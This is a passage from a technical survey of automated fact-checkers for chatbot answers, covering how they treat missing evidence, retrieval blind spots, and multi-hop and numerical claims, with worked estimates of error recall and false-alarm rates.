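Asking the model again is especially unlikely to help with a confident error about an obscure subject. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95, and checked where the model ranked the correct answer's first token among all possible tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the median rank was 6 on questions about common facts and 42 on questions about obscure ones. In about a third of the obscure cases, the correct token ranked below the top 100. With rankings this low, a user could ask many more times without getting the right answer.

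Models also make errors about well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped a small Llama model's answers by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. In the least-viewed group, 5 per cent of answers were correct and 94 per cent were errors unconnected to anything the model had learned about the subject. In the most-viewed group, 52 per cent were correct and 14 per cent were errors built on real associations with the subject. A warning that appeared only for obscure subjects would miss these errors.

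### Two ways to read silence

Suppose a chatbot writes that the glaciologist Marit Solvang spent the winter of 1962 in Chile. A search finds a short biography and a page on the Gråtind glacier, and neither mentions Chile. A checker could flag the claim because nothing supports it, or pass it because nothing contradicts it.

FActScore flags claims on which Wikipedia has no evidence, since Min and colleagues' "not supported" label also covers them. BAFE, a checker from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, searches Wikipedia and then Google, and counts a claim as an error if neither supports it. *ElementCheck* (2026) checks claims against Google results and gives each one of three verdicts. It calls a claim supported if the results back every part of it, and refuted if they contradict some part and no result supports that part. It labels all other claims "not enough evidence",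 including those on which the results disagree.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) also uses three verdicts, and its results show how much the treatment of undecided claims matters. GPT-5 mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and a smaller OpenAI model checked claims from them. Where Wikipedia had an article on the subject, it supported 68.4 per cent of the claims, refuted 1.2 per cent and left 30.5 per cent undecided. The model's factual precision is 68 per cent if undecided claims count against it, as they would in FActScore, and about 98 per cent if they are left out, as in the paper's own formula.

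The main systems follow these rules when they find nothing decisive:

| System | Treatment of a claim without decisive evidence |
|---|---|
| FActScore | Not supported, the same label as for a contradicted claim |
| SAFE | Not supported |
| VeriScore | Unsupported, the same label as for a contradicted claim |
| BAFE | Factual error, after both Wikipedia and Google fail to support it |
| Factcheck-GPT | The judge falls back on its own knowledge |
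| FaStfact | A separate verdict for the user, but non-supported in the score |
| ElementCheck | A separate verdict, shared with claims on which the evidence conflicts |
| LLMpedia | A separate verdict, left out of precision |

A separate verdict for claims without support avoids labeling them as errors, but users still have to decide whether to trust them. If a program deletes these claims as though they were false, or hides the verdict to keep the page tidy and so presents them as true, users can't make that decision themselves.

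### What each reading costs

The earlier formula for error recall, *e*[*rj* + (1 − *r*)*d*], shows the effect of each choice. Suppose an error has a 0.9 chance of surviving extraction (*e*), and the judge has a 0.9 chance of reading decisive evidence correctly (*j*). Suppose also that the chance of the search finding such evidence (*r*) is 0.8 for a well-known subject and 0.3 for an obscure one. The chance of a flag without decisive evidence (*d*) is 1 if the checker flags every claim that lacks such evidence, and 0 if it flags none of them.

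For a well-known subject, flagging silence gives a recall of 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2), or 83 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the judge misreads supporting evidence plus the chance that the search finds none, which is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 28 per cent. The other cases work in the same way:

| Rule | Subject | Error recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag silence | Well known | 83% | 28% |
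| Flag silence | Obscure | 87% | 73% |
| Ignore silence | Well known | 65% | 8% |
| Ignore silence | Obscure | 24% | 3% |

These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- Extraction never turns a true claim into a false one.
- The search finds decisive evidence equally often for true and false claims.
- The judge is equally good at reading support and contradiction.
- The judge never mistakes an irrelevant page, or a page about a namesake, for decisive evidence.

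When the checker flags claims that the search results don't address, its recall is higher for obscure subjects, at 87 per cent instead of 83. It makes most of those catches because it flags most claims, whether true or false. Suppose that 60 of 100 claims about an obscure person are false. The checker flags about 52 of them along with 29 of the 40 true claims, so 64 per cent of its flags are right, compared with 60 per cent if it flagged claims at random.

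If the checker doesn't flag claims just because the search results don't address them, it flags few claims, but those flags are more reliable. It also passes about 45 of the 60 false claims and 39 of the 40 true ones, so more than half of the claims it passes are false.

No setting of *d* solves this, because a value between 0 and 1 only trades missed errors for false alarms. A higher *r* helps under either rule, because fewer verdicts then depend on a lack of evidence. A checker with a third verdict, "not enough evidence", would avoid guessing, but it would have to give that verdict for about 70 in every 100 claims about the obscure person.

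### Contradictions are harder to find than support

When little has been written about a subject, a search works less well for false claims than for true ones. A diary or an obituary might mention that Solvang spent the winter in Chile if she did, but hardly anyone would have had a reason to write down that she didn't. A search can usually refute such a claim only by finding a statement that excludes it, such as a report that she spent that winter in Oslo.

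Dates and birthplaces are easier to refute because a person has only one of each, so a page with the right value contradicts every wrong one. A person can have any number of awards, journeys, friendships and minor jobs. In Saeed and Razniewski's audit, Wikipedia contradicted only about 1 in 26 of the claims it did not support. The audit searched one article per subject, so it may have missed contradictions elsewhere. But the refutation rate of 1.2 per cent may be too high, because a human who reviewed 99 sampled verdicts found 24 refutations, compared with the model's 33.

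This example keeps the chance of finding support for a true claim about an obscure subject at 0.3 but lowers the chance of finding evidence against a false one to 0.1. If the checker ignores claims for which it finds no evidence either way, its error recall falls from 24 to 8 per cent. If it flags them, recall rises slightly, from 87 to 89 per cent, because fewer errors now depend on the judge reading a contradiction correctly. The false-alarm rates stay the same.

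The imbalance also gives silence some value as evidence. Let *a* be the chance that the search finds support if the claim is true, and *b* the chance that it finds a contradiction if the claim is false. When it finds neither,

odds that the claim is true = earlier odds × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, as in the table above, silence is just as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it is not evidence either way. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.1, silence lowers the odds that the claim is true by about a fifth. A claim that had a 40 per cent chance of being true now has a 34 per cent chance, which is weak grounds for calling it an error.

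### When absence is good evidence

A source's failure to mention a claim is strong evidence against it when *a* is close to 1, meaning that the source would almost certainly mention the fact if it were true. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Min and colleagues noted that her Wikipedia page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her. Suppose the claim initially has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If such pages together would list 95 per cent of real appearances and never list false ones, finding no mention lowers that chance to about 5 per cent.

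They put a second claim in the same category, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to various charities, because his page does not mention any donations. That omission is much weaker evidence, since an encyclopedia has little reason to record every gift. If it would mention donations for only one in ten people who had made them, the omission would lower the chance that the claim is true only from 50 to 47 per cent.

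Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims. In 7, annotators found the error only by reading the whole page, while in 13 others a single sentence from Wikipedia contradicted the claim. A judge given only five passages can't rule out a claim as an annotator with the whole page can, because a sixth passage might support it. In a separate sample of 30 wrong verdicts by the ChatGPT judge, 70 per cent involved passages with no direct evidence either way.

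A checker could therefore treat absence as evidence under three conditions:

1. The source aims to be complete for this kind of fact, as a filmography or a list of prizewinners does.
2. The judge has the whole list, in a version recent enough to include the event.
3. The list covers the right person, under every name that the person used.

The third condition matters for actors who changed their names and for people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

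*Peerify* (2026), a test of whether claims in peer reviews match the papers under review, makes a similar distinction. A claim is "not supported" if the paper contradicts it or if the content it describes is demonstrably absent, and "not determined" if the paper doesn't settle the matter. This distinction is easier to apply to a single paper than to the web, because a judge can read the whole paper.

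If a chatbot invents a glacier, no page will contradict it, and the only sign of the error may be that a search finds nothing. A checker that doesn't count missing results as evidence will therefore pass every claim about the glacier. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare real ones. Counting missing results can lead a checker to the opposite mistake, rejecting a real glacier that nobody has written about, because the search comes back empty in both cases.

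A judge may also report that the passages don't address a claim when they do bear on it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a case in which the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The reference verdict was "refuted", but the judge answered that the passages contained nothing about the event itself. That is literally correct, but most readers would take the story's origin as a strong reason to disbelieve it.

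### Looking in more places

If one page doesn't support a claim, a checker can look at others. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the whole web for evidence of them to see how much Wikipedia leaves out. They found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention.

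This suggests that about 10 per cent of such flags are false alarms, although with only 30 claims the true share could be from 2 to 27 per cent. The other 27 claims could still be true, since the web may also lack the answer.

When few claims have support, a checker can wrongly flag a large share of the true ones, even if only 10 per cent of the unsupported claims are true. As a rough illustration, suppose Wikipedia supports 16 of 100 claims about the most obscure people. If a tenth of the other 84 are true, there are about 24 true claims in all, and a checker limited to Wikipedia will flag about 8 of them, or a third.

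BAFE is meant to avoid these false alarms without searching the web for every claim. It first checks each atomic claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, a model rewrites the claim to stand alone, and BAFE sends one query to Google. This can clear true claims that the first page does not support. For example, a chatbot's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which the film's page supports but Flaherty's does not.

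*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* compared three checkers on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full access to the internet labelled each claim, and the majority decided:

| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

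BAFE agreed with people more often than SAFE did, although SAFE sends five queries per claim. According to the paper, this is because a Wikipedia article gives the judge more context than search snippets do, and because SAFE's repeated searches often return duplicates or distracting results.

BAFE probably improves on FActScore mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Its second step reviews only the claims that failed the first, so it can clear a flagged claim but can't catch an error that the first step passed. It can also wrongly clear a false claim that the first step caught. If each step independently accepted 10 per cent of the false claims it reviewed, the two together would accept 19 per cent of all false claims.

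The agreement figures are also a poor guide to the share of errors BAFE catches. In the same paper, BAFE found support for 90 to 95 per cent of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies. If the 786 claims were about as accurate, a checker that passed every claim would have scored about as well as BAFE.

More pages can also make the verdicts worse. In the GPT-5 results above, adding search results lowered the share of supported claims by 8 to 12 percentage points for every group of well-known subjects. The extra pages cannot have removed any support from the collection. A likelier explanation is that the judge still received only five paragraphs, and less useful ones from the new pages displaced some from the subject's own article.

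The extra pages raised the share of claims that were supported on rare subjects for the two small models, and they clearly helped GPT-5 in individual cases too. For example, the article on Tropical Storm Edouard did not support GPT-5's claims about heavy rain and local flooding, but the search results did. Only pages that link to the article supported GPT-5's claim that the storm never reached hurricane strength.

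When just one page supports a true claim, the verdict depends on whether the search returns that page. *GroundedGEO* (2026) points out that even a judge that makes no mistakes must change its verdict when the only supporting passage is removed, if it relies solely on the passages it receives. A checker should therefore distinguish claims that fail against good evidence from claims for which the search found too little evidence. In the second case, it can search again or ask a person.

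### Pages that exist but stay hidden

The evidence may be in the collection without the search ever returning it. Many systems rely on dense retrievers, which compare texts by their numerical representations. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, show that such retrievers miss some entities again and again. They tested each entity in four steps:

1. They took an entity *x*, such as a church, and found other entities linked to it in Wikidata, such as Romanesque architecture.
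2. They used the opening paragraph about each linked entity *t* as a query.
3. They mixed the paragraph about *x* with 799 paragraphs about things that have no direct link to *t*.
4. They checked whether the retriever ranked *x* among the top *k* results, with *k* set to 50.

The Retrieval Probability Score is the share of queries for which it did. If *T*ₓ is the set of linked entities, then

RPSₖ(*x*) ≈ (1 / |*T*ₓ|) × Σ 𝟙[*x* is in the top *k* for query *t*]

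where the sum runs over every *t* in *T*ₓ. Contriever, a widely used retriever, averaged about 0.11. Picking 50 of the 800 paragraphs at random would score 0.06, so it did little better than chance. Newer retrievers such as ReasonIR did better, but they too had entities that they consistently missed.

A small program could predict an entity's score from its numerical representation alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78 depending on the retriever, so operators can find the entities a retriever is likely to miss before anyone runs a search. The remedy, called Argus, finds entities with a predicted score below 0.3, adds background about them from Wikipedia to the documents that mention them, and stores the expanded versions alongside the originals. Across eight retrievers and three test sets, this improved the ranking quality of the top ten results by an average of 4.5 points on a standard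 100-point measure.

The problem is probably smaller in claim checking than these scores suggest. A claim about Solvang contains her name, so her page is easier to find from the claim than from a paragraph about glaciology. Blind spots are also a separate problem from obscurity, since every entity in the test had a Wikipedia page. Argus works by adding background text, so it can help when the retriever misses a well-documented entity, but not when nobody has written about the entity.

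*Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) tested systems that find facts about businesses in six African countries, where company registers are only partly online and many company websites are out of date or block automated visitors. These systems don't check claims, but both tasks require deciding what to conclude when a search finds nothing. Of the 150 queries, 66 were about a named company, for example whether it was operating and where it had its head office. In 24 of these, the researchers had invented the company, after checking that no real one matched the name.

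The best of the three systems ran one web search, read the top five results and had to cite a page for every value it gave. It gave no values for the invented companies. For real companies, it found a supported value for 78 per cent of the facts that some public page stated. It left about 61 facts about real companies blank, calculated from the published rates, and a public page stated the answer for about half of these. A blank was therefore about as likely to come from a failed search as from missing information. The true share of failed searches may be higher, because a fact that nobody in the study found counted as unavailable.

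### Evidence about something else

A search for an obscure subject usually returns near matches, such as pages about the region, the profession or a person with a similar name. The judge has to recognise that these pages don't show whether the claim is true.

Some judges learn to answer "not enough information" only when the search finds nothing. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a small judge on examples in which that label always came with a blank placeholder instead of a passage. It labelled new blank examples perfectly, but when given 54 scientific claims with related but inconclusive passages, it labelled none of them "not enough information". A judge trained with unrelated passages labelled 22 per cent correctly and marked 57 per cent as supported. Training on near misses raised the share labelled correctly to 69 per cent. A general-purpose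 Qwen model with 7 billion parameters handled these cases well, but failed in the same way after it was trained on blank placeholders.

Shared names make near misses more likely. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues found that duplicate names become more common as subjects become less popular. An answer about one obscure river can pass the check because of evidence about another, even if the answer itself never confuses the two. Zhao and colleagues removed names with several meanings from their test, so their results don't measure this problem.

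Gibba and colleagues label evidence "wrong entity" when it comes from a page about a company other than the one in the question. In one case, a system answered a question about Dana Pharmaceuticals with a directory page that lists Dana Drugs Limited. The label made a large difference to the results for Konexium, a research tool that searches in several steps and checks each company it finds. Konexium never gave a correct answer about a named company. In 20 of the 21 cases where it searched, it reported other companies instead, including 17 for one invented name.

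Two human annotators checked 38 claims about Konexium against the cited pages. They judged 97 per cent of the claims supported, but they ignored a written rule that the page must concern the right company. Applying that rule to their labels lowered the figure to 50 per cent. The annotators also got two of five control questions wrong, so the team reported its human check as a failure and relied on an AI judge. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 98 per cent of the same claims. The first author founded Konexium, so the poor result does not favour his own product.

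## Can they check a claim that no single passage states?

A search can also fail on a well-documented subject if the facts that decide a claim are on different pages. To settle a multi-hop claim, a checker must combine facts from two or more passages. Older tests contain few such claims. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that more than 87 per cent of the claims in FEVER, a widely used test set, need only one Wikipedia article. A checker can therefore do well on FEVER even if it can barely combine evidence.

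Some claims also require a comparison, a count or a calculation. The examples below are about Solvang and Tindvik Instruments, an equally invented maker of measuring equipment:

| What the check requires | Claim | What one search might return | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining facts | Solvang's thesis adviser was born in Chile. | Solvang's biography | The adviser's name and birthplace |
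| Comparing or ranking | Tindvik is the second-largest employer in its town. | Tindvik's staff numbers | Staff numbers for the other employers |
| Counting | Solvang led seven expeditions. | Pages on three of them | A complete list |
| Calculating | Tindvik's sales doubled in three years. | News of record sales | Sales in both years |
| Ordering in time | Solvang finished her thesis before the Gråtind survey. | A page on the survey | The date of the thesis |
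| Establishing cause | The survey led the government to found an institute. | Pages that mention both | Evidence that one brought about the other |

All these results are relevant, but none is enough to confirm or refute the claim. The ranking claim is hard to search for because it doesn't name Tindvik's competitors, so a query made from its words won't either. A source that mentions three expeditions neither confirms nor refutes a count of seven unless its list is complete. Two dates settle the order of events only if they are precise enough, which they aren't if both pages just say 1953.

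### A chain of three facts

Suppose a chatbot writes that Solvang's thesis adviser was born in Chile, and that this is false. The checker needs three answers:

1. Who was Solvang's thesis adviser? The university catalogue names Henrik Dahl.
2. Where was Henrik Dahl born? His obituary says Mendoza.
3. Which country is Mendoza in? An atlas shows it in Argentina.

The questions must be asked in order because each one contains the answer to the one before. Neither "Dahl" nor "Mendoza" appears in the claim, so a search for the claim's words would find the obituary only by luck. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* gives a similar example, the claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. The last passage needed to check it states that a city called Alder is in France, and "France" is the only content word it shares with the claim.

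Suppose the catalogue also names an examiner, Ragnar Lie, and the model picks him by mistake. Lie was born in Valparaíso, which is in Chile, so the checker marks the false claim as supported. The checker answered the second and third questions correctly, and every page it cites is genuine.

This reversal needs a coincidence, because most wrong advisers would not come from Chile. The checker would usually still reject the false claim, though for the wrong reason. When the claim is true, almost any wrong adviser leads to a false alarm. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain is right 73 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of the failed chains happen to end in the country the claim names, error recall is about 99 per cent and the false-alarm rate is about 26 per cent. This assumes that the checker always gives some answer at each step.

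Confident errors make the coincidence more likely. The chatbot may have written "Chile" because it had learned that Lie was the adviser. If the same model answers the first question from memory, it will probably name Lie again and miss the error. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tests one procedure that requires a quotation for each intermediate answer. A program confirms that the quotation appears in the source before the answer goes into the next query. This stops a model from inventing an adviser, but a genuine quotation that mentions Lie could still pass the check.

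### A calculation

The next claim is that Tindvik's sales doubled between 2019 and 2022. A search for it might return a news story saying that sales grew 23 per cent in 2022, which is true but covers only one of the three years. The company's annual report has the figures:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, million kroner | 345 | 412 | 430 | 560 | 690 |

The check has five steps:

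1. Decide what "sales" means. Here it is the revenue of the whole company.
2. Find sales in 2019, which were 412 million kroner.
3. Find sales in 2022, which were 690 million kroner.
4. Confirm that both figures use the same currency and cover the same businesses.
5. Divide 690 by 412, which gives 1.67.

Sales would have had to reach 824 million to double, so the claim is false. The checker can look up the two years in either order, but it must first settle the definition, which determines which figures to look for.

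If the judge reads one column too far to the left, it divides 690 by 345, gets exactly 2 and approves the claim. A wrong intermediate answer is more likely to hide an error here than in the chain about Chile, because a ratio can only reach the threshold or fall short of it. If 27 per cent of checks used a wrong number, and half of those put the ratio on the wrong side of the threshold, error recall would be about 86 per cent and the false-alarm rate about 14 per cent.

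Correct figures can still mislead if they are rounded. A newspaper might give Tindvik's sales as 0.4 billion kroner in 2019 and 0.7 billion in 2022. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 1.44 to 2.14, so a checker cannot tell from these figures whether sales doubled. The word "doubled" is also approximate. Most readers would accept it for a ratio of 1.97 but few would for 1.67, so the checker needs a rule for how close to 2 the ratio must be.

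A program can divide correctly and still produce nonsense if the units differ, such as when one figure is in kroner and the other in euros. Percentages are easy to confuse too, because a rise from 4 to 5 per cent is a rise of one percentage point but also of 25 per cent.

Facts can also go out of date. Tindvik may have been the town's second-largest employer in 2019 and the fourth-largest by 2022. A claim without a date usually refers to the time of writing, so the checker has to compare the date the claim was written with the date of each page it finds.

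Two sources can give different figures because they define the quantity differently. If Tindvik had sold a division in 2021, it might leave that division out of later reports and restate 2019 sales as 340 million. Sales of the remaining business would then have doubled. *QuanTemp* (Venktesh V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a collection of numerical claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, includes a real case about unemployment in Ohio. The speaker gave the rate as 7.2 per cent, or over 10 per cent counting people who had stopped looking for work. A page that gives one rate could seem to contradict the other.

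Another *QuanTemp* claim was that families earning $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more under a Republican tax plan. The evidence does contain $794, but it is the average increase for about 8 million households whose taxes would rise, 6.5 per cent of the nearly 122 million households in the bottom three fifths by income. The fact-checkers rated the claim false, but a judge that only looked for a matching number would have passed it.

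### Asking one question at a time

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *QACHECK*, describe a system that breaks a check into questions. To test whether sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea, it would ask how deep the sea is and then how far sunlight penetrates water. The system repeats these steps:

1. A model reads the claim and the answers collected so far, and decides whether they are enough for a verdict.
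2. If they are not, it writes the next question.
3. An answering module replies and supplies evidence.
4. A model checks that the new answer adds something useful. If it doesn't, the system discards it and writes another question.

When the model has enough information, or after five rounds, a final step gives the verdict and explains it. Users see each question with its answer and evidence, so they can find any step that went wrong.

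QACheck's answering module can search Wikipedia, but by default InstructGPT generates a passage about the question from what it learned in training, and a second step takes the answer from that passage. The "evidence" a user sees is then the model's own output, which does not protect against confident errors. QACheck must also rate every claim true or false, even if it could not answer one of its questions. The team lists this as a limitation.

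### Planning the check as a program

ProgramFC, from Pan, Wu and colleagues, writes out the whole check before it looks at any evidence. For the claim that both James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were born in Canada, the program is:

1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada.
2. Ask who directed *Interstellar*.
3. Verify that the person named in step 2 was born in Canada.
4. Rate the claim true only if steps 1 and 3 both succeed.

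Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, writes the program after seeing 20 examples. A smaller model, FLAN-T5, then answers the questions and verifies the simple claims. ProgramFC can also write five programs for the same claim and take a majority vote.

When it uses Wikipedia, ProgramFC searches separately for each step. By step 3 it has the name Christopher Nolan, which the original claim does not contain. Searching this way found more of the paragraphs needed for a verdict, with the largest improvement (37 per cent) on claims that needed four articles. However, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* found that more elaborate search procedures did not consistently make verdicts more accurate.

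To find out why ProgramFC failed, annotators examined 300 of its wrong verdicts, 100 for each number of hops, meaning the number of articles a claim needs:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program was wrong | 29% | 38% | 77% |
| The program was right, but a step gave a wrong answer | 71% | 62% | 23% |

ProgramFC's errors on short chains were usually wrong answers to sensible questions, while on long chains the questions themselves were more often wrong. According to one four-hop claim, Emery, a ghost town, was near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up which city was near Emery, then checked whether that city was near the one by the Turnpike. It should have checked whether Emery itself was near the city by the Turnpike.

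The wording of most claims in these tests shows which facts to combine. This is less obvious for a claim such as "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", which requires comparing the dates of his life with the date the laptop was invented. In preliminary tests, ProgramFC struggled to plan checks of this kind. It also took four to five times as long to judge a claim as FLAN-T5, which did so in one step.

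### Scores by number of hops

HoVer is a set of claims that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles to check. Both systems' results on it are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for each verdict. With two possible verdicts, random guessing scores about 50.

| Hops | FLAN-T5 in one step, with search | ProgramFC, with search | ProgramFC, with ideal evidence | ProgramFC, from memory | QACheck |
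|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 69.0 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 54.3 | 55.7 |
| Three | 60.2 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Four | 55.4 | 57.7 | 66.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 |

QACheck scores only slightly better than guessing, but its scores probably don't show how well checking with search works, because its default module answers from memory. The paper also compares QACheck with ProgramFC's results without search.

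For the ideal-evidence column, the team gave ProgramFC the articles that annotators had marked as necessary. This closed only 14 to 21 per cent of the gap between the score with search and a perfect score, so most of the remaining errors came from planning the check or reading the evidence. Voting among five programs did not always help. On four-hop claims with search, the vote scored 57.7, while a single program scored 59.2.

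These models date from 2023 or earlier, and a current one would probably plan better and misread less. The results are more useful for showing where long checks fail than for predicting how current models would score.

FEVEROUS, another set of Wikipedia claims, adds tables. Its annotators marked the sentences or table cells that support or refute each claim. A checker has to find the right page and table, then choose the cells and read each one with its row and column headings. Without the headings in the table of Tindvik's sales, the judge can't tell which number is for 2019. The checker may also have to combine a cell with a sentence elsewhere, such as a note that the figures exclude a division.

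ProgramFC's test left out this part of the problem because it used only the 2,962 claims that annotators had settled with sentences alone. On those, ProgramFC scored 68.1 with search and 92.7 with ideal evidence, which closes 77 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Search was therefore the main weakness for these claims, whereas most errors on HoVer remained even with ideal evidence. Better search can thus help much more with some kinds of complex claim than with others.

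### Numerical claims

*QuanTemp* contains 15,514 claims from 45 fact-checking organisations. Venktesh V and colleagues labelled each claim true, false or conflicting, which mostly means partly right. They collected evidence through Google but removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites, so that a checker couldn't simply find the published verdict.

Their basic checker selects three snippets and passes them to a small trained judge. The team tried searching with the claim itself and with yes-or-no questions that GPT-3.5 wrote about it. They also supplied the fact-checkers' own explanations as ideal evidence. The macro-F1 scores, which with three labels can fall well below 50, were:

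| Type of claim | Share of the set | Claim as query | Questions as queries | Ideal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 47% | 49.6 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Dates and times | 27% | 60.3 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Ranges | 15% | 48.8 | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Comparisons | 11% | 40.7 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| All | 100% | 52.5 | 57.1 | 62.9 |

Questions helped most with comparisons, where a single query is least likely to find both quantities. But they can miss a false premise that a claim implies. One claim was that the American immigration agency ICE spends four times as much to detain a person for a year as a public school spends on a student. The annotators noted that this falsely implies ICE holds people for more than a year. Questions about the two costs alone would not reveal that.

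With ideal evidence, the score rose only to 62.9, even though that evidence was a fact-checker's explanation, which usually makes the verdict clear. The judge, a language model with about 355 million parameters, may be part of the reason. A version trained on financial questions handled numbers better and raised the score with search from 57.1 to 58.3. General-purpose models did worse in these tests. GPT-3.5 scored 47.0 with search and 53.4 with ideal evidence, and GPT-4 scored 36.5 with search. The team observed that GPT-3.5 often extracted the right information but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

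CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking systems, included a task on numerical claims in 2025. According to *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entrant's report, teams received the top 100 passages from a keyword search for each claim and gave the claim one of the same three labels. In their overview of the task, Venktesh V, Setty and colleagues (2025) count 258 valid entries from 13 teams, in English, Spanish and Arabic.

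The same team came first in all three languages, with macro-F1 scores of 59.5 in English, 50.3 in Spanish and 96.0 in Arabic. The English score is close to the best result from the original *QuanTemp* tests, though the test claims may differ. The runner-up in Arabic scored 63.5. A lead that large may reflect something unusual about the Arabic data, so the English and Spanish scores are probably a better guide to how well these systems work.

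The 2026 task tests whether a system can recognise good reasoning. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 separate lines of reasoning about each training claim, with varying amounts of randomness (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). Teams train a model to rank them, and the top-ranked ones determine the verdict. If 12 of the 20 used Tindvik's 2018 sales by mistake and 8 used the 2019 figure, a majority vote would give the wrong answer, but a good ranking would put the 8 correct ones first.

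The organisers judge teams on their verdicts and on how many useful lines of reasoning they place in the top five. They label reasoning as useful if it leads to the correct verdict. This could reward a lucky mistake, such as a calculation that uses the wrong year but still finds that sales did not double. Ranking also doesn't help against a confident error, because all 20 attempts would repeat it.

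*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (Venktesh V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025), a newer collection, links each numerical claim to its relevant evidence. Researchers can use these links to check whether a search found the right pages before they attribute an error to the judge.

### Claims about causes and broad trends

Many claims in longer answers have no obvious sub-questions. Song and colleagues found that claims from GPT-4's answers to general questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies. They also examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers and book continuations, half of which VeriScore had marked as supported. The supported claims resembled statements in an encyclopedia, and the search snippets stated them almost directly. The snippets contained no direct evidence against the unsupported claims, which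 failed because the snippets did not mention some part of the claim or did not connect its parts.

One such claim was that people in Japan had seen stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. Another was that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world. Checking that would require many documents and some agreement about what counts as an edge. Song and colleagues conclude that an "unsupported" verdict on claims like these does not show whether the model made something up.

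Claims about causes are especially difficult to check. One answer included the claim that winning a karate championship in 1968 had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm that he won and that he had the reputation without learning whether the win strengthened it. Dates can refute a causal claim, because an effect cannot come before its cause, but the right order of events does not prove one. To support the claim, the checker must find a source that explains the connection and judge whether that source is reliable. It cannot do this if the extractor has already dropped the causal link, which Liu and colleagues found SAFE sometimes does.

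### Recall on false claims of these kinds

The two teams published only macro-F1 for HoVer, so we can only estimate error recall. If true and false claims were equally common, and ProgramFC did equally well on both, its score of 57.7 on four-hop claims would mean it caught about 58 per cent of the false claims and wrongly flagged about 42 per cent of the true ones. With ideal evidence, it would catch about 67 per cent and wrongly flag about 33 per cent. The real figures could be quite different, because a checker that accepts a claim only if every step succeeds will tend to reject more claims, both true and false.

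*QuanTemp* reports F1 for each label. Because 57 per cent of its test claims are false, a checker that labels everything false scores 72.6 on the false label. A checker that searched with the claim itself scored lower, at 70.6, while one that searched with questions scored 79.8. By the formula used earlier for FActScore, the checker that searched with questions labelled at least 66 per cent of the false claims as false.

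A user would also want a warning about conflicting claims, so every label except "true" should count as a flag. If the checker that searched with questions used the label "true" as often as the fact-checkers did, it flagged about 89 per cent of the false and conflicting claims, but also about 48 per cent of the true ones. With ideal evidence, the figures are about 90 and 43 per cent. The judge learned mostly from false claims and may have used "true" less often than the fact-checkers did, which would make both rates higher.

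Those rates would produce too many false warnings in a chatbot, where most claims are true. If 20 of 100 numerical claims in its answers were false, the checker would flag about 18 of the false claims and about 39 of the true ones, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

None of these tests separates confident errors from others. Researchers could do so directly by writing pairs of claims that differ in one fact, such as the country where Solvang's adviser was born, and keeping the pairs in which a model repeatedly asserts the false version. A pair would count as a success only if the checker flags the false claim and accepts the true one, because a checker that rejects every chain it can't complete would flag both. Researchers could also vary which fact in the chain is wrong, to find out whether checkers miss mistakes about the adviser's identity more often than mistakes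 about his birthplace.

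## Does the system find the available evidence and read it correctly?

A checker can miss the wrong date for Marit Solvang's survey in two ways. Its search may not return the page that gives 1953, or the judge may have that page and still accept 1958 because of the passage about aerial photographs.

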